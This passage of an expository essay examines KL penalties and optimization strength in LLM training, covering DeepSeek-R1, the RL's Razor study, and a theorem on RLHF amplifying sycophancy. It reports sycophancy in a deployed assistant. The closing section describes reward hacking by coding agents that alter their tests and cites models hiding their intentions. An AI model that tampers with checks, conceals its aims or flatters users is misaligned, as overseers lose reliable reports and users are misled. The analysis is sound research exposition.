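The premise that optimization against learned rewards is weak looks right for these models, but they are all old. The developers of the leading closed assistants generally don't publish their KL coefficients, the KL their policies reach or how long they train against learned rewards, so outsiders can't tell how strongly most of the assistants people now use are optimized against a reward model.

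### Stronger optimization with verifiable rewards

Developers have optimized reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, much harder. Lambert calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documentation of how to train one, and says Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow the same approach. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 100,000 filtered examples of reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards "until convergence", and finished with a mixed stage that added reward models trained on preferences.

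*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the first stage of reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns nothing, the optimal policy at this coefficient multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. The penalty therefore barely limits how strongly the policy can favour correct answers. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which loosened the restraint further.

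DeepSeek relaxed the limit on the size of each update as well. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2. DeepSeek set the range to 10, so the objective rewarded raising a token's probability until it was 11 times what it had been under the policy that generated the batch. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower setting can discard the training signal from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

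DeepSeek was more careful with learned rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it avoided neural reward models when training an earlier version, R1-Zero, to prevent reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. It added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only at the end, after the model had learned to reason. DeepSeek was willing to optimize very hard against a check but evidently didn't trust a learned reward under the same pressure, which supports the sceptic's view.

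Even when a model is trained against a check, its output can have flaws that the check doesn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and mixed several languages. When training the full model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Why reasoning training can do without a penalty

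A KL penalty lowers the reward for every departure from the starting model, including departures the developer wants. Suppose a model learns to reason over 5,000 tokens in a style that differs from the starting model's by 0.05 nats per token, for a total KL of 250 nats. At InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty would subtract 5 points of reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the policy would score higher by keeping its old style and getting the answer wrong. At DeepSeek's coefficient, the penalty would subtract only 0.25 points. Some researchers leave the penalty out of reasoning training.

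They can do this because a correct answer stays correct however unusual the reasoning that led to it. The check is as accurate far from the starting model as it is nearby, which isn't true of a learned reward model. The success of reasoning training therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work well under strong optimization, but not that learned preference rewards can.

The regret-based method of Wang and colleagues trains against a learned reward without an explicit KL penalty, and uses the measured KL only to determine how large the reward model's errors might be. However, the gold reward they report is the peak, so a developer would still need to know when to stop training.

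### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep a policy near its starting model even without a KL penalty. They were studying forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns a new one. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no KL penalty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on demonstrations of the same tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks.

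As the models trained with reinforcement learning got better at the new task, their scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. The models trained on demonstrations lost much of their earlier ability, especially when the new task was mathematics. The loss corresponded to each model's KL divergence from the starting model, which was much smaller after reinforcement learning at the same accuracy on the new task.

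The researchers then looked for the best predictor of forgetting in a small network that they could train many times. It had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so there were many equally good solutions. KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. For the language models the figure was 0.71. (These figures use the KL averaged over the starting model's responses. The direction used elsewhere in this discussion, averaged over the policy's responses, did almost as well in the small network, at 0.93.)

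Unlike training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own responses and also teaches it from wrong answers. Either difference might explain the result. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Models trained on their own responses stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

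Their explanation is that a policy can only reinforce responses it already gives. With a pass-or-fail reward, they prove that under certain conditions training converges to the policy with the smallest KL from the starting model among all those that always succeed. If the starting model succeeds with probability $p$, this policy keeps the successful responses in their original proportions and drops the rest, so its KL is $-\log p$. Even for a problem the starting model solves only 1% of the time, that is 4.6 nats. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that generally doesn't include neural networks, so a real policy may end up further from the starting model.

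A policy can therefore stay close to its starting model as a by-product of training, without anyone having chosen a limit. This makes little difference to the sceptic's argument, which needs only that policies stay close. But the by-product depends partly on the reward. If the reward is a check that responses either pass or fail, it stops pushing the policy to change once every response passes. A reward model nearly always scores some response a little higher than the policy's current ones, so training against it can keep changing the policy.

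Gao and colleagues' policies also learned from their own responses, and without a penalty their KL divergence from the initial policy kept growing. Learning from its own responses may slow a policy's drift when it is trained against a learned reward, but the developer still has to stop the drift. *RL's Razor* measured lost skills rather than exploited reward errors, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

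### Sycophancy and the amplification theorem

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a deployed assistant that seems to have followed preference signals too far. The updated model was extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite a 2025 OpenAI report that attributes a regression in behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals in training. They then examine when optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic.

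Their main theorem follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. Under the optimal policy, the trait's frequency is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the normalizer $Z$, which is its average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the trait's original frequency gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

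Optimization makes a trait, good or bad, more common if the trait is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward among the starting model's responses. When optimization is very weak, this means that responses with the trait score higher on average than those without it.

A slight bias among raters can be enough. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time, and that raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives agreement a lead of 0.2 points. If the scores otherwise vary in the same way for both kinds of response, the optimal policies behave as follows:

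| KL coefficient β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

Because training is short, a real policy would stop well before the last row. But a KL budget would offer little protection, because raising a behaviour from 10% of responses to all of them takes only 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average gap between an ideal reward model's scores for agreeing and non-agreeing responses equals the raters' average log odds of choosing the agreeing one. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model learn their bias more precisely. Better reward models allow stronger optimization when the problem is that they mispredict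 raters, but here the problem is the raters' bias, which stronger optimization would make worse.

A shared bias does not always grow with optimization pressure. In a counterexample from the paper, agreeing responses all score 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If half of the starting model's responses agree with the user and 1 correction in 100 scores 3, agreement rises to 70% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 60% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 3% at $\beta = 0.25$, because the high-scoring corrections displace the agreeing responses. As $\beta$ falls, a trait becomes more common only while it is positively correlated with reward among the current policy's responses.

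Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The larger reward models did no better.

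They then tested whether this predicted the effect of optimization. As $n$ grew, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average across all questions could therefore miss the harm.

The researchers acknowledge a confounder in the scores. They obtained the two kinds of response by giving the model different instructions, so the agreeing responses may also have been more encouraging or confident in style, and the reward models may have rewarded that style rather than the agreement.

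As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing sycophancy, but do not test it. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting such agreement during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

### Checks can be exploited too

Verifiable rewards avoid the biases of raters, but they are also proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. An agent that writes software may be able to change the tests that check its work. The paper also cites evidence that models that learn such shortcuts can go on to behave badly in other ways, such as hiding their intentions.

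A small KL penalty would do little to stop a coding agent from tampering with its tests. If the agent initially tampers once in 1,000 attempts, tampering every time requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the initial model. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be less than 0.01 points, compared with a full point for passing.

Strong optimization works only as far as the check captures what the developer wants, so these failures limit what we can conclude from the success of reasoning models. They aren't direct evidence about RLHF, because the agent that changes its tests is exploiting a program it can edit, whereas a sycophantic assistant may be giving raters exactly what they chose.
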